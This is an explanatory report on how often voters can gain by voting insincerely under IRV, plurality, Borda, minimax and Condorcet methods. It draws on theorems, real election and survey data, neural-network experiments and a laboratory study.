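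Even on one line, the median can be far from the middle of the spectrum. If 55 voters are at −1 and 45 are at 1, the median voter is at −1, and a candidate there beats one at 0 by 55 to 45. If six voters then move from −1 to 1, the median moves to 1. The survey data contain milder cases, such as the two-peaked model of Tennessee, where the average voter is at 0.10 and the median voter is at 0.21. A winner near the median there is more conservative than the average voter. People who want the majority to prevail can accept this, but those who want less polarized politics may prefer a winner closer to the average.

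Measuring how far real winners are from the median is also difficult. Atkinson and Ganz compared the ideology of congressional districts, estimated from surveys, with that of their representatives, estimated from roll-call votes. A one-unit difference between districts on the survey scale corresponded to a difference between their representatives of 1.66 units on the roll-call scale in the Congress that began in 2009, and 2.06 units in the 118th Congress. The increase shows that representatives became more extreme relative to their districts, but because the two scales have different units, the figures don't measure how far representatives were from the median voter.

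A polarized electorate may also have very few voters at its median. Suppose 48 voters are at −1, four at 0 and 48 at 1, with a candidate at each point. The central candidate beats each rival by 52 to 48, although only four voters rank her first. If she wins, 96 voters are one unit from the winner, whereas if either rival wins, 48 voters are two units away and four are one unit away. The total distances are almost the same, 96 and 100, so the main arguments for electing her are that a majority prefers her to each rival and that 48 voters avoid their worst outcome.

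First places are a poor measure of support, because they depend heavily on who else is running. In the 100-voter example, B has 25 first places with C in the race and 60 without C, although no voter has changed her opinion of B. Many people might still refuse to accept a winner with so few first places. The follow-up paper raises this as a problem for Condorcet methods, since in a three-candidate election the Condorcet winner has the fewest first places whenever IRV elects someone else.

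## How often a group of voters can gain by voting insincerely

The previous two sections mostly assumed that voters report their true preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every reasonable method sometimes gives voters a reason to vote insincerely. To find out how often, researchers check many profiles to see whether an insincere vote could succeed in each.

A method is individually manipulable in a profile if a single voter can get a winner she prefers by changing her ballot while everyone else votes sincerely. It is coalitionally manipulable in a profile with sincere winner W if, for some other candidate X, a group of voters who prefer X to W can make X win by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. The members of the group may cast different ballots, and they need to agree only that X is better than W.

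In a large election, one ballot matters only if the result is almost a tie. No single voter in the 100-voter example can change the winner under any of the methods discussed here. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie therefore study groups in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, because a group's opportunities to gain by voting insincerely do not disappear as the electorate grows.

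Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, gives the French presidential election of 2002 as an example. In the first round, Jacques Chirac received 19.9% of the votes, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.9% and the socialist Lionel Jospin 16.2%. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82.2%. Some polls suggested that Jospin would have beaten any opponent in the second round. If they were right, the voters who preferred Jospin to Chirac could have elected Jospin in the first round by all voting for him.

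### Compromising and burying in the 100-voter example

In the example, 40 voters rank the candidates ABC, 35 CBA, 13 BAC and 12 BCA. Plurality and IRV elect A, whom the CBA voters rank last. Under IRV, six of those voters can elect B by putting B first. B then has 31 first places to C's 29, so IRV eliminates C, and B beats A by 60 to 40. This strategy, called compromising, means ranking a less-preferred candidate higher than one sincerely would to help that candidate win.

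The same move works under plurality, but it takes 16 voters because B has to overtake A, whose 40 votes do not change. Under IRV, B only has to overtake C, and each voter who switches adds a vote to B and takes one from C.

Condorcet-IRV elects B, so now the 40 ABC voters have a reason to vote insincerely. If 16 or more of them vote ACB, C beats B, B beats A and A beats C. With no Condorcet winner, the method falls back on IRV, which elects A. (Fifteen are enough if a tie with C stops B from being the Condorcet winner.) Ranking a rival insincerely low to make it lose is called burying.

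Under minimax, the ABC voters cannot elect A by burying B. A's defeat by B stays at 20 votes, because they already rank A above B. If 16 or 17 of them bury B, B's defeat by C is still smaller than C's defeat by A, and B wins. If 19 or more bury B, the winner is C, their last choice. The CBA voters cannot elect C either. They could make B lose a head-to-head contest only by ranking A above B, and A would then be the Condorcet winner.

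Under Borda, too, no group of voters can gain by voting insincerely here. B wins with 125 points, against 93 for A and 82 for C. The ABC voters already give A as many points as they can, so they could help A only by ranking B last. At least 33 of them would have to do so to bring B below 93, and that would raise C to at least 115, above A. The CBA voters already give C as many points as they can, and C still trails A.

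In this election, some group can gain under plurality, IRV and Condorcet-IRV, but no group can under minimax or Borda. A single example can show how a manipulation works, but not how often one is possible. On average, the order is nearly the reverse, with IRV and Condorcet-IRV among the hardest methods to manipulate and Borda among the easiest.

### Adding a Condorcet provision

Condorcet-IRV adds one rule to IRV, which is to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Any voting method can add the same rule. Durand and colleagues prove that for most methods, if no group of voters with a given set of preferences could gain by voting insincerely before the rule was added, none can afterward.

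The theorem applies to every method under which more than half of the voters, if they know the other ballots, can make any candidate win. Plurality, IRV, Borda, approval voting and all Condorcet methods meet this condition. Under Borda, for example, if 49 voters vote ABC, the other 51 can elect C by voting CBA, which gives C 102 points, B 100 and A 98. They need to know the other ballots to decide how to rank A and B, because if they voted CAB, A would win with 149 points.

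The proof starts from a profile in which the original method is safe and elects W. No majority of voters can prefer a rival to W, because that majority could make the rival win. If the number of voters is odd, W therefore beats every rival and is the Condorcet winner, so the method with the provision also elects W. If the number is even, W may tie with a rival, but nobody else can be the Condorcet winner, so W still wins.

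Now suppose that some voters who prefer X to W change their ballots. They already rank X above W, so X cannot gain any votes against W and still does not beat W head to head. X is therefore not the Condorcet winner on the new ballots, and can win only if there is no Condorcet winner and the original method elects X. But this would contradict the assumption that no group can gain by voting insincerely under the original method in this profile.

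In the 100-voter example, Borda is safe, so Black's method, which is Borda with the provision, must be safe as well.

For many methods, the provision also prevents manipulation in some profiles where it would otherwise be possible. Durand and colleagues call a candidate a resistant Condorcet winner if, for every pair of rivals, more than half of the voters prefer that candidate to both. No Condorcet method is manipulable when such a candidate exists. If a group tries to elect a rival, then for any third candidate, more than half of the voters prefer the winner to both the rival and the third candidate. Those voters have no reason to join the group, so the winner keeps a majority against every other candidate.

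*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) gives an example with nine voters and five candidates. One voter ranks A first. The other eight rank A second, and each of the other four candidates is first on two of their ballots. For any two rivals, five of the nine voters prefer A to both, so A is a resistant Condorcet winner. But plurality does not elect A, and IRV eliminates A first. Under either rule, seven voters prefer A to the winner and can elect A by ranking A first. With the provision, A wins when everyone votes sincerely, and no group can gain by voting insincerely.

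The theorem implies that the search for the least manipulable method, among those that let a majority force its choice, can be limited to Condorcet methods. But it compares a method only with its own Condorcet version, so a Condorcet method can still be easier to manipulate than some other method that isn't one. Minimax, for example, is manipulable much more often than IRV.

Truncated ballots restrict the result further, because the proof requires more than half of all voters to prefer the Condorcet winner to each rival. Durand and colleagues give an IRV election with tied rankings in which a looser version of the provision, requiring only that more voters prefer the winner to each rival than the reverse, makes a previously safe set of ballots manipulable. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich beat Peltola head to head, but only 46.6% of all ballots ranked him above her, so the version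 that the theorem covers would not have elected him.

### Manipulability rates on real preferences

Durand compared voting methods on two collections of real preferences. The first contains ballots that FairVote collected from 162 American IRV elections, with 3 to 11 candidates and between 1,560 and 299,107 voters. Many of these ballots rank only a few candidates, so he filled in the missing preferences at random, several times for each election. The second collection consists of 2,243 sets of films that Netflix users rated.

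Deciding whether some group can manipulate an IRV election is computationally hard, so the software classifies each profile as manipulable, not manipulable, or undecided.

Durand (2025) reports in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* that no group of voters could manipulate IRV in 96.3% of the American profiles and 95.9% of the Netflix ones. In 37% of the American profiles, one candidate has more than half of the first places, so no group can manipulate IRV. A group can manipulate it in about 6% of the rest. This is in line with the earlier section, where seven of the 182 American elections without a first-round majority gave some voters a reason to compromise.

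Condorcet-IRV and four similar methods are within three percentage points of IRV in both collections. One of them, Benham's method, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until there is a Condorcet winner among those left. It is manipulable in 3% of the American profiles, with less than 1% undecided. The differences among these methods are too small to rank them with confidence.

The other methods do clearly worse. Minimax is manipulable more often than IRV, plurality more often than minimax, and Borda more often than plurality. Approval and range voting are manipulable in more than 59% of the American profiles and more than 93% of the Netflix ones. No Condorcet method can exceed either figure, because the remaining profiles have a resistant Condorcet winner. The American figures for approval and range voting are the least certain, because they depend on a guess about how voters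 would convert rankings into approvals or grades.

These results agree with Durand's thesis, in which Borda, approval and range voting were particularly manipulable across several random models and experiments. Condorcet-IRV's usual lead was doubtful when Durand generated preferences from a political spectrum. Several other methods, including plurality with a runoff, also did well in that case.

### Why IRV is hard to manipulate

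IRV's resistance to manipulation is surprising because IRV fails monotonicity and the Condorcet criterion. Durand (2025) explains it using a model called perturbed culture. Each voter has the same fixed ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. The model is impartial culture (IC) when θ is 0, and preferences become more concentrated as θ increases.

For each of the three methods he studied, θ has a critical value. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the method is manipulable approaches 1 exponentially fast when θ is below the critical value, and 0 exponentially fast when θ is above it.

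The calculation for plurality is short. Suppose there are m candidates, and let A be the one at the top of the shared ranking. A's expected share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/m. The voters who prefer some rival X to A make up a share of (1 − θ)/2, and the best they can do is all vote for X. They succeed if

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

which is the same as θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2). The critical value is therefore 1/7 with three candidates and 1/5 with four.

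For IRV the critical value is 0, however many candidates there are. To defeat A, a group that supports X must get A eliminated while X is still in the race. With k candidates left, A's expected share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is above the average of 1/k. The group cannot reduce this share, because none of its members ranks A first while X remains. A therefore never has the fewest first places in these rounds, so IRV never eliminates A.

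This argument does not depend on the model. Durand calls a candidate C a super Condorcet winner if, for every set of two or more candidates that includes C, C has more than 1/k of the first places when everyone outside the set is removed from the ballots, where k is the size of the set. The condition for sets of two means that C is a Condorcet winner. If a super Condorcet winner exists, both IRV and Condorcet-IRV elect that candidate, and no group can manipulate the result under either method.

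With three candidates, a super Condorcet winner is a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first-place votes. In the 100-voter example, B has a quarter of them, which allows the CBA voters' compromise. In Alaska in August 2022, Begich had 28.5%, also less than a third.

A super Condorcet winner exists in 96.2% of the American profiles and 94.1% of the Netflix ones. These profiles account for nearly all of those in which IRV is safe. A candidate who is only slightly more popular than the others will often be above average in every set, so the definition is easier to meet than it looks.

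### Manipulability under impartial culture

Under IC no candidate has any expected advantage, and most methods become manipulable in almost every large election. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush had earlier proved this for minimax, plurality and Borda. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) prove in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that IRV is an exception. As the electorate grows, the probability that some group can manipulate IRV approaches the following limits.

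| Candidates | IRV manipulable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 4 | 34.7% |
| 5 | 49.9% |
| 10 | 88.0% |
| 14 | 96.2% |

In large IC elections, IRV is almost always manipulable when there is no super Condorcet winner. In that case, the IRV winner has a below-average share of first places within some set of candidates. Every contest is close under IC, so a small fraction of voters can get everyone outside the set eliminated first. These voters can then spread their votes among the winner's rivals in the set so that the winner comes last. The limits in the table are therefore the probabilities that no super Condorcet winner exists.

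With three candidates, their general formula gives a simple expression. A candidate has to beat each of the two rivals and have more than a third of the first places. As the electorate grows, the three margins approach a normal distribution. The correlation between beating one rival and beating the other is 1/3, and each has a correlation of 1/√2 with the margin in first places. The probability that all three margins are positive for one of the candidates leads to a limit of

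1/4 − (3/4π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 0.169.

Of this 16.9%, 8.8 percentage points come from elections with no Condorcet winner. The other 8.1 points come from elections with a Condorcet winner whom less than a third of voters rank first.

Plurality with a runoff is the same as IRV when there are three candidates, but with four or more its limit is 100%. Let W be the sincere winner. About half of the voters prefer another candidate, X, to W. Suppose a share α of these voters put X first and the rest put a third candidate, Y, first. X and Y must both overtake W to reach the runoff, and Y can do so only if α is less than (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of candidates. X must then beat Y in the runoff, which requires α to be more than 2/3. No value of α meets both conditions with three candidates, but any value between 2/3 and 3/4 does with four.

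### Critical values for other methods

Durand's 2026 comparison extends the calculation of critical values to the standard ranked methods. The table gives each method's critical value, the θ above which the method becomes safe in large electorates, so lower is better.

| Method | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | Limit with many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0% | 9.1% | 20% |
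| Minimax, ranked pairs | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Nanson, Kemeny | 14.3% | 20% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Minimax has a critical value of 1/7 because of burying. Again let A be the favoured candidate, and suppose a group supports X. The group can bury A by ranking a third candidate, Y, above it, so that A's only remaining support against Y comes from voters who prefer A to both X and Y. Their expected share is θ + (1 − θ)/3. The manipulation fails if this share is greater than X's support against A, which is (1 − θ)/2, and it is greater when θ is above 1/7. Minimax can also be safe when the share is smaller than the rival's support. In the 100-voter example, minimax is safe even though only 25 voters prefer B to both rivals and 40 prefer A to B.

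Black's method needs a higher concentration. If burying removes A's majority against Y, there may be no Condorcet winner, in which case the Borda count decides. A is certain to keep that majority only if θ + (1 − θ)/3 is more than 1/2, which means θ must be above 1/4.

Durand then compared the order of the methods in this model with their order on the American and Netflix profiles that have five candidates. The model's order closely matches the order in each collection, although manipulation is possible far more often in the Netflix profiles. The main exceptions are Coombs's method and Bucklin. The model also predicts fairly well how the order changes with the number of candidates. For example, plurality with a runoff starts level with IRV, then falls behind minimax at nine candidates in the model and at seven or eight in the Netflix data. IRV's manipulation rate stays below 12% in the Netflix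 data for every number of candidates from 3 to 11.

This is good evidence about elections in which one candidate is generally stronger than the rest. But perturbed culture, like a Mallows model with a single centre, has only one favoured ranking, so it cannot produce two opposed camps of voters. If each voter instead draws a ranking with probabilities equal to the proportions in the 100-voter example, IRV is manipulable in almost every large election, while minimax and Borda almost never are. The low rates for IRV therefore depend on how seldom real elections have a Condorcet winner with few first-place votes. The risk of manipulation, like that of monotonicity failure, is much higher in a close race between three strong candidates than in the average election.

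### The cheapest way to win in 110 real elections

Critics of IRV sometimes worry that a campaign could win through an elaborate strategy, such as having some of its supporters vote for a weak rival. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) looked for such opportunities in 110 real elections: 54 New York City Council primaries in 2021, 52 Alaskan elections in 2024, and four multi-seat elections in Portland.

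For each losing candidate, the study calculated the smallest number of extra ballots that would have made that candidate win, and how those ballots would have to be marked. In one New York district, for instance, Jenny Low would have needed extra ballots equal to 17.07% of those cast, all supporting her. When the search was limited to fewer than 20% extra ballots, the strategy that needed the fewest ballots in all 110 elections was to add votes for the candidate rather than help a rival.

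This is reassuring about campaigns that try to bring out more voters, but the study does not measure coalitional manipulability, because it adds new ballots and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The 100-voter example would pass the study's test. B needs 11 extra first-place votes to win under IRV and C needs seven, and supporting a rival instead would not take fewer votes in either case. Yet six of the existing voters can change the winner by voting insincerely.

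### Information, coordination and counter-strategies

The usual objection to coalitional manipulability is that it assumes the group knows how everyone else will vote, its members coordinate perfectly, and nobody else responds. Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, note that the measure ignores counter-threats, and that we learn little about how difficult manipulation is from knowing that it is possible.

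They give a Borda election with eight voters: two ACB, two ABC, three BCA and one CAB. On their scale, where a second place earns half a point, A wins with 4.5 points to B's 4 and C's 3.5. Only the three BCA voters prefer B to A, and they cannot help B further because they already rank B first and A last. But if all three vote CBA, they elect C, their second choice. If one of them votes sincerely, A and C tie. The profile counts as manipulable even though the manipulation needs all three voters and elects C rather than the runner-up, B.

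Pritchard and Wilson therefore propose measuring the size of the smallest group that can succeed. Under IC this is typically of order √n for n voters. In an electorate of a million, that is around a thousand people, which is a tiny share but still a lot to organise.

A group also needs more coordination to manipulate some methods than others. If all its members must cast the same ballot, the Condorcet versions of IRV are manipulable in at most 1% of the profiles in either of Durand's collections. This restriction makes no difference under approval voting, range voting and plurality, because any group that can succeed can do so with identical ballots.

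Durand answers the objection differently: "Manipulation is good. Manipulability is bad." He sees nothing wrong with voting strategically, but he faults a method under which sincere ballots defend voters' opinions less well than insincere ones would. The French left in 2002 did not coordinate, and many of its voters regretted their ballots afterwards. De Panafieu and colleagues likewise interpret the measure as regret after a sincere election rather than as a forecast of strategic voting.

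On this view, making manipulation difficult is not an advantage. Durand imagines 25 voters who all rank 26 candidates in the same order, from Z, the best, down to A. Each votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins, with ties going to the alphabetically first. If everyone sincerely votes against A, the winner is B, whom they all rank second to last. To elect Z, the voters must each vote against a different one of the other 25 candidates, which means 24 of them must vote insincerely. The difficulty of coordinating this protects nobody and keeps the voters from a result they would all prefer.

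The regret interpretation handles coordination well, but counter-strategies less well. In the 100-voter example under Condorcet-IRV, the ABC voters might regret not burying B. But if they had, six CBA voters could have stopped them by putting B first. B would then win either as the Condorcet winner or under IRV, no matter how many ABC voters had buried B. Under IRV, by contrast, if seven CBA voters compromise by putting B first, the ABC voters can't respond in a way that elects A. They would have to get B eliminated by moving first-place votes to C, and C would then beat A in the final count.

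Coalitional manipulability counts each case as one manipulable profile, although only the second gives the group a result that its opponents cannot undo. It also leaves out what voters know when they vote, so it cannot measure how much a voter who is unsure about the other ballots should expect to gain by voting insincerely.

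## How much a single voter can expect to gain under uncertainty

A voter usually has only a rough idea of how others will vote and can't control their votes. Her incentive to vote strategically is the expected utility of her best ballot minus that of her sincere ballot, given her beliefs about the other ballots. This incentive depends on how strongly she feels about the candidates and how likely her ballot is to change the result, unlike coalitional manipulability.

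### Pivotal events under plurality

One ballot can change the outcome only in a pivotal event, such as a tie for first place. Suppose that a coin flip settles ties. If the other voters leave X and Y level at the top, a vote for X raises X's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1. If they leave X one vote behind, it raises that chance from 0 to 1/2. When each of these situations has probability p, the vote is worth

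p × (u(X) − u(Y)),

where u is the voter's utility. Adding this up over all rivals Y gives the value of voting for X rather than staying home.

In the 100-voter example, A has 40 first places, C has 35 and B has 25. Suppose voters expect roughly this result, and each values her favourite at 10, her second choice at 6 and her last choice at 0. Let p be 3% for A and C, 0.4% for A and B, and 0.2% for B and C.

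| Voters | Ranking | Value of voting for favourite | Value of voting for second choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | 0.316 | −0.004 | −0.320 |
| 35 | C, B, A | 0.308 | 0.016 | −0.292 |
| 13 | B, A, C | 0.036 | 0.164 | +0.128 |
| 12 | B, C, A | 0.048 | 0.172 | +0.124 |

B's supporters gain by abandoning B, because a tie between A and C is much more likely than a tie involving B. The CBA voters do better by voting sincerely, although 16 of them could elect B by acting together. A single CBA voter cannot count on 15 others to join her, and without them she is more likely to affect the result if she votes for C.

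Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, made this calculation for 24,923 respondents to surveys of the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. They used each respondent's 0 to 10 ratings of the parties as utilities. Their model of uncertainty is centred on the actual result in each constituency, and the vote share of a party expected to get 30% has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

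In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, the Conservative narrowly beat the Liberal Democrat, and the estimated probability of a tie between them was about 8 in 100,000. A Green supporter who also rated the Liberal Democrats at 10 and the Conservatives at 0 could expect to gain about 0.0008 points by voting Liberal Democrat. No respondent in the sample had a much larger incentive. In this model, tie probabilities are inversely proportional to the number of voters, so doubling the electorate halves every expected gain but does not change which vote is best.

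About a third of the respondents had a positive incentive to vote insincerely. Of these, 38.7% cast the best insincere vote, compared with 3.5% of the others. People evidently respond to incentives this small, though they may be following a simple rule, such as voting for their favourite among the parties with a chance of winning, rather than estimating probabilities.

A voter's best choice can depend on how strongly they prefer one party to another. In Colne Valley in 2010, Labour finished third, narrowly behind the Liberal Democrats. Eggers and Vivyan calculate that a Labour supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour would have gained by voting Liberal Democrat, while one who liked them only slightly more than the Conservatives would have done better to vote Labour.

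### Pivotal events under IRV

Under IRV, a ballot can also matter by breaking a tie over which candidate to eliminate. *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* (Baltz 2025) distinguishes ballots that elect a candidate the voter ranked from ballots that change the order of elimination and elect someone the voter didn't rank. The paper's invented example has 240,000 voters and uses the names of four candidates from Alaska in 2022. One more voter ranks Chris Bye first, Begich second and Palin third, and leaves out Peltola. Without her ballot, Bye would be eliminated first and Palin would win. Her ballot saves Bye, so IRV eliminates Begich first. Begich's votes pass to Bye, Palin finishes last in the next round, and Palin's votes elect Peltola.

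In the 100-voter example, the important tie is between B and C for last place. Suppose A is safe from elimination, B would certainly beat A in the final count, and C would have a 30% chance of beating A. Consider a CBA voter who puts B first instead of C. If B and C are tied among the other voters, her switch changes which of them survives. If either leads by one vote, it does so half the time. If each of these three situations has a 2% probability, her chance of changing the survivor is 2% + 1% + 1% = 4%.

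If C survives, her expected utility is 30% × 10 = 3. If B survives, it is 6, which is 3 more. Compromising therefore gains her 4% × 3 = 0.12. Her ballot supports B or C against A in the final count whether or not she compromises, so she loses nothing there.

With these numbers, 35 voters have an incentive to vote insincerely under IRV and 25 under plurality. The average incentive over all 100 voters is also higher under IRV, at 0.042 against 0.032. But this election is unusually bad for IRV because the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-place votes, so comparing the two methods requires a large sample of elections.

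### Plurality and IRV in 160 surveys

In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki summarize a comparison of plurality and instant runoff voting (IRV) that they published in the Journal of Politics in 2024. They used preferences from 160 election surveys, with about 220,000 respondents in all, to calculate each respondent's expected gain from the best ballot under each method. They varied how precisely voters could predict the result and how many other voters voted strategically.

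When beliefs were fairly precise and strategic voting was not widespread, the average gain was about five times higher under plurality than under IRV. The gap widened when beliefs were vaguer and more of the other voters were strategic. The main conclusions held when the researchers let the voting method affect people's preferences or the number of parties.

However, when beliefs were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, the share of voters who could gain from voting strategically was higher on average under IRV than under plurality, and much higher for some sets of preferences, though the gains were smaller. Voters therefore sometimes have reason to think about strategy under IRV, even if those who ignore it lose less on average than they would under plurality.

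Eggers and Nowacki found that these opportunities tended to disappear when other people also voted strategically. The 100-voter example shows how this can happen. If a CBA voter expects five of the others to put B first, she expects B and C to be level at about 30 first places each, which increases her incentive to compromise. But if she expects 20 to do so, she expects B to lead C by about 45 to 15. C will then almost certainly be eliminated whatever she does, so she has little to gain by compromising.

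Under plurality, strategic voting by some voters increases the incentive for others to do the same. As B's supporters move to A or C, a tie involving B becomes less likely, so the remaining supporters lose less by abandoning B. If B has no chance and the probability of a tie between A and C stays at 3%, a BCA voter gains 3% × 6 = 0.18 by voting for C, up from 0.124.

Greater uncertainty also weakens the incentive to compromise under IRV, because compromising helps only if B and C are nearly tied and B is much more likely than C to beat A. Suppose the CBA voter is less sure about the final count and thinks B has a 75% chance of beating A and C has a 45% chance. B's survival is then worth 75% × 6 = 4.5 to her and C's is worth 45% × 10 = 4.5, so she gains nothing by compromising.

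Baltz simulates how often casting a ballot, rather than abstaining, changes the winner. For two invented types of electorate, this probability was of a similar size under plurality and IRV, and he suggests that the two methods may offer similar strategic opportunities. This seems to conflict with the fivefold gap, but a sincere ballot can also be pivotal, as a CBA voter's vote for C is in the plurality example. A high chance of being pivotal therefore does not imply a gain from insincere voting. The survey results are better evidence about that gain.

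### Neural networks with limited information

Surveys of large electorates are of little use for studying committees, where one member can often change the result. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) studied elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. They trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically on behalf of a single voter while everyone else voted sincerely.

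Each network received the voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election:

- the number of first places for each candidate
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each head-to-head comparison
- the margin in each head-to-head comparison
- the winner of each comparison and the order of the margins by size
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely.

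The network assigned a probability to every possible ranking (720 with six candidates), including the voter's sincere one, and the voter submitted the ranking with the highest probability.

The measure of success is the gain in expected utility as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst candidates:

(EU(submitted ballot) − EU(sincere ballot)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

*How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) includes a four-voter election that can illustrate the formula. Three voters submit BAC, BAC and CAB. The fourth ranks the candidates ABC and receives $40 if A wins, $30 if B does and $20 if C does. Under Borda, her sincere ballot leaves A and B tied on 5 points, for an expected $35. If she votes ACB, A wins with 5 points to B's 4, and she gets $40. The gain is (40 − 35)/(40 − 20), or 0.25.

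Holliday and colleagues averaged this gain over thousands of elections from each of three models: independent random utilities, as in Weber's model, a two-dimensional spatial model, and a Mallows model. As a baseline, they calculated the average gain of an ideal manipulator, who knows every ballot and always finds a best response. The eight methods were plurality, IRV, Borda, Black's method, Nanson's method, minimax, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. Split Cycle deletes the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and elects whoever is left undefeated. With three candidates and no tied margins, it elects the same candidate as minimax. Stable Voting refines Split Cycle to produce fewer ties.

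Borda was the easiest method to exploit. Relatively small networks could do it knowing only who beats whom head to head. Black's method was also vulnerable, since it uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality was highly manipulable as well, and knowing the order of the candidates by first-place votes helped about as much as knowing the exact totals. With six candidates, first-place totals were enough to profitably manipulate only plurality and perhaps Borda. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting* (2026) notes that a plurality voter who knows the current scores can tell whether strategic voting would help, although polls give her only an uncertain estimate of them.

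The ideal manipulator gained more under IRV than under some other methods, but the networks captured much less of that gain. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. In the spatial model, even the best networks could not learn to exploit either method, or Nanson's.

Whether minimax and Split Cycle resist manipulation better than IRV depends on the kind of information the manipulator has. Networks given only the winner under sincere voting achieved 30 to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under IRV, but gained almost nothing or lost under minimax and Split Cycle. In the other two models, networks given the head-to-head results gained slightly more under minimax and Split Cycle than under IRV.

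Some networks gained less than zero on average. A voter who used the same information perfectly would never do so, because she could always vote sincerely. The results are therefore lower limits on what a voter could gain, and a network's failure does not prove that its information was useless. The results also depend on details that would hardly matter in a large election. For example, Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, when head-to-head ties are possible.

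### Why the order differs from the order for groups

Borda resists strategic voting poorly, whether by groups or by single voters, and plurality resists it fairly poorly. The results for groups and single voters differ mainly on IRV and minimax. Groups can manipulate minimax much more often than IRV, but in committees a single voter gains less from manipulating minimax than from manipulating IRV.

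Under minimax, one voter can do very little against a Condorcet winner W. If she prefers X, she already ranks X above W, so W beats X by at least one vote whatever she does. By burying W, she can at most turn a one-vote win over some third candidate into a one-vote defeat. X's worst defeat is also by at least one vote, so X can at best tie with W. If the number of voters is even, W beats every other candidate by at least two votes. She can at most reduce a two-vote win to a tie, so X cannot win.

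A large group does not face this limit. It can turn a comfortable win for W into a defeat heavier than X's loss to W, and minimax then ranks X above W. Under IC, such a group almost always exists in a large electorate. De Panafieu and colleagues contrast their results, which allow groups of any size, with work by Xia in which at most B voters can manipulate and the probability of success falls roughly as B/√n. Some group can therefore almost always manipulate a method even when a single voter almost never can.

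The size of the electorate matters for IRV too. When 11 voters choose among six candidates, each candidate has fewer than two first-place votes on average, so ties and near-ties for elimination are common, and one voter can often change who is eliminated. The large American elections usually have a super Condorcet winner, in which case not even a group of voters can manipulate IRV.

Coalitional manipulability also assumes that a group knows all the other ballots, while every network had only a summary of them. To vote strategically under IRV, a voter needs to know which candidates are close to elimination and where their votes would go next, and neither first-place totals nor head-to-head results fully determine that. The networks did poorly against IRV, which suggests that it is harder to exploit in practice than its baseline implies.

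A committee has more reason to rely on the networks' results, while a country has more reason to rely on the survey results and the rates for groups. But the surveys compare IRV only with plurality, so they don't show whether an uncertain voter in a large electorate would have more to gain under IRV or minimax.

### Computational hardness

Some researchers have hoped that voters would be unable to work out how to manipulate a voting method. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that deciding whether even one voter can manipulate IRV is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved every case of this problem quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in a large class quickly, and nobody knows such an algorithm. Problems at least this difficult are called NP-hard, and manipulating Nanson's method to elect a particular candidate is one of them.

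These proofs concern the hardest cases as the number of candidates grows without limit. A voter who knows the other ballots can try every possible ranking. There are six with three candidates, 120 with five and about 3.6 million with ten, few enough for a computer to check. Even for groups, de Panafieu and colleagues cite an exact algorithm for IRV whose running time is proportional to m! × n, for m candidates and n voters. Neural networks also learned to exploit Nanson's method despite its hardness, under two of the three models and with up to six candidates.

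Uncertainty is probably a greater barrier to strategic voting than computational difficulty. According to *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026), a voter under many methods cannot be sure that an insincere ballot is safe unless she knows a significant portion of the other votes. Her preferred candidate may lose because she misjudged other people's opinions or because an unexpected group turned out, and a faster computer does not help with either problem.

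### Whether complexity makes people vote sincerely

Supporters of IRV often argue that people who cannot work out a strategic vote will vote sincerely. Dellis and Kröger tested this in a laboratory experiment with 104 participants. Each participant voted with three computerized voters and saw their ballots before casting her own. She earned $40 if her first choice won, and $10 less for each place lower the winner was in her ranking. The participants voted under both IRV and Borda in the same six situations, three with three candidates and three with four. Everyone first had to pass a test on how the method worked.

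The table gives the results for participants' first attempts. A ballot can belong to more than one row.

| Ballot | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the highest expected payoff | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Sincere | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Sincere except that the top two are swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| Most similar to the other voters' ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

IRV made strategic voting harder than Borda did. Under IRV, participants cast the ballots that were best in a given situation almost as often in situations where those ballots were not best (34.4% of the time). Under Borda, they did this only 20.4% of the time, so they were responding to the situation. Experience also helped less under IRV. When participants repeated a situation in which they had found a best ballot, 92% found one again under Borda, compared with 61% under IRV.

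But complexity did not lead participants to vote sincerely, and the small difference in sincere voting between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Under IRV, participants were almost twice as likely to swap their top two candidates as to vote sincerely. This swap is the usual compromise under plurality, and many made it whether or not it helped. In a situation where the sincere ballot was the only best response under both methods, 54.8% cast it under Borda and 22.1% under IRV. Participants would have earned more under IRV if they had submitted the ballots they cast under Borda.

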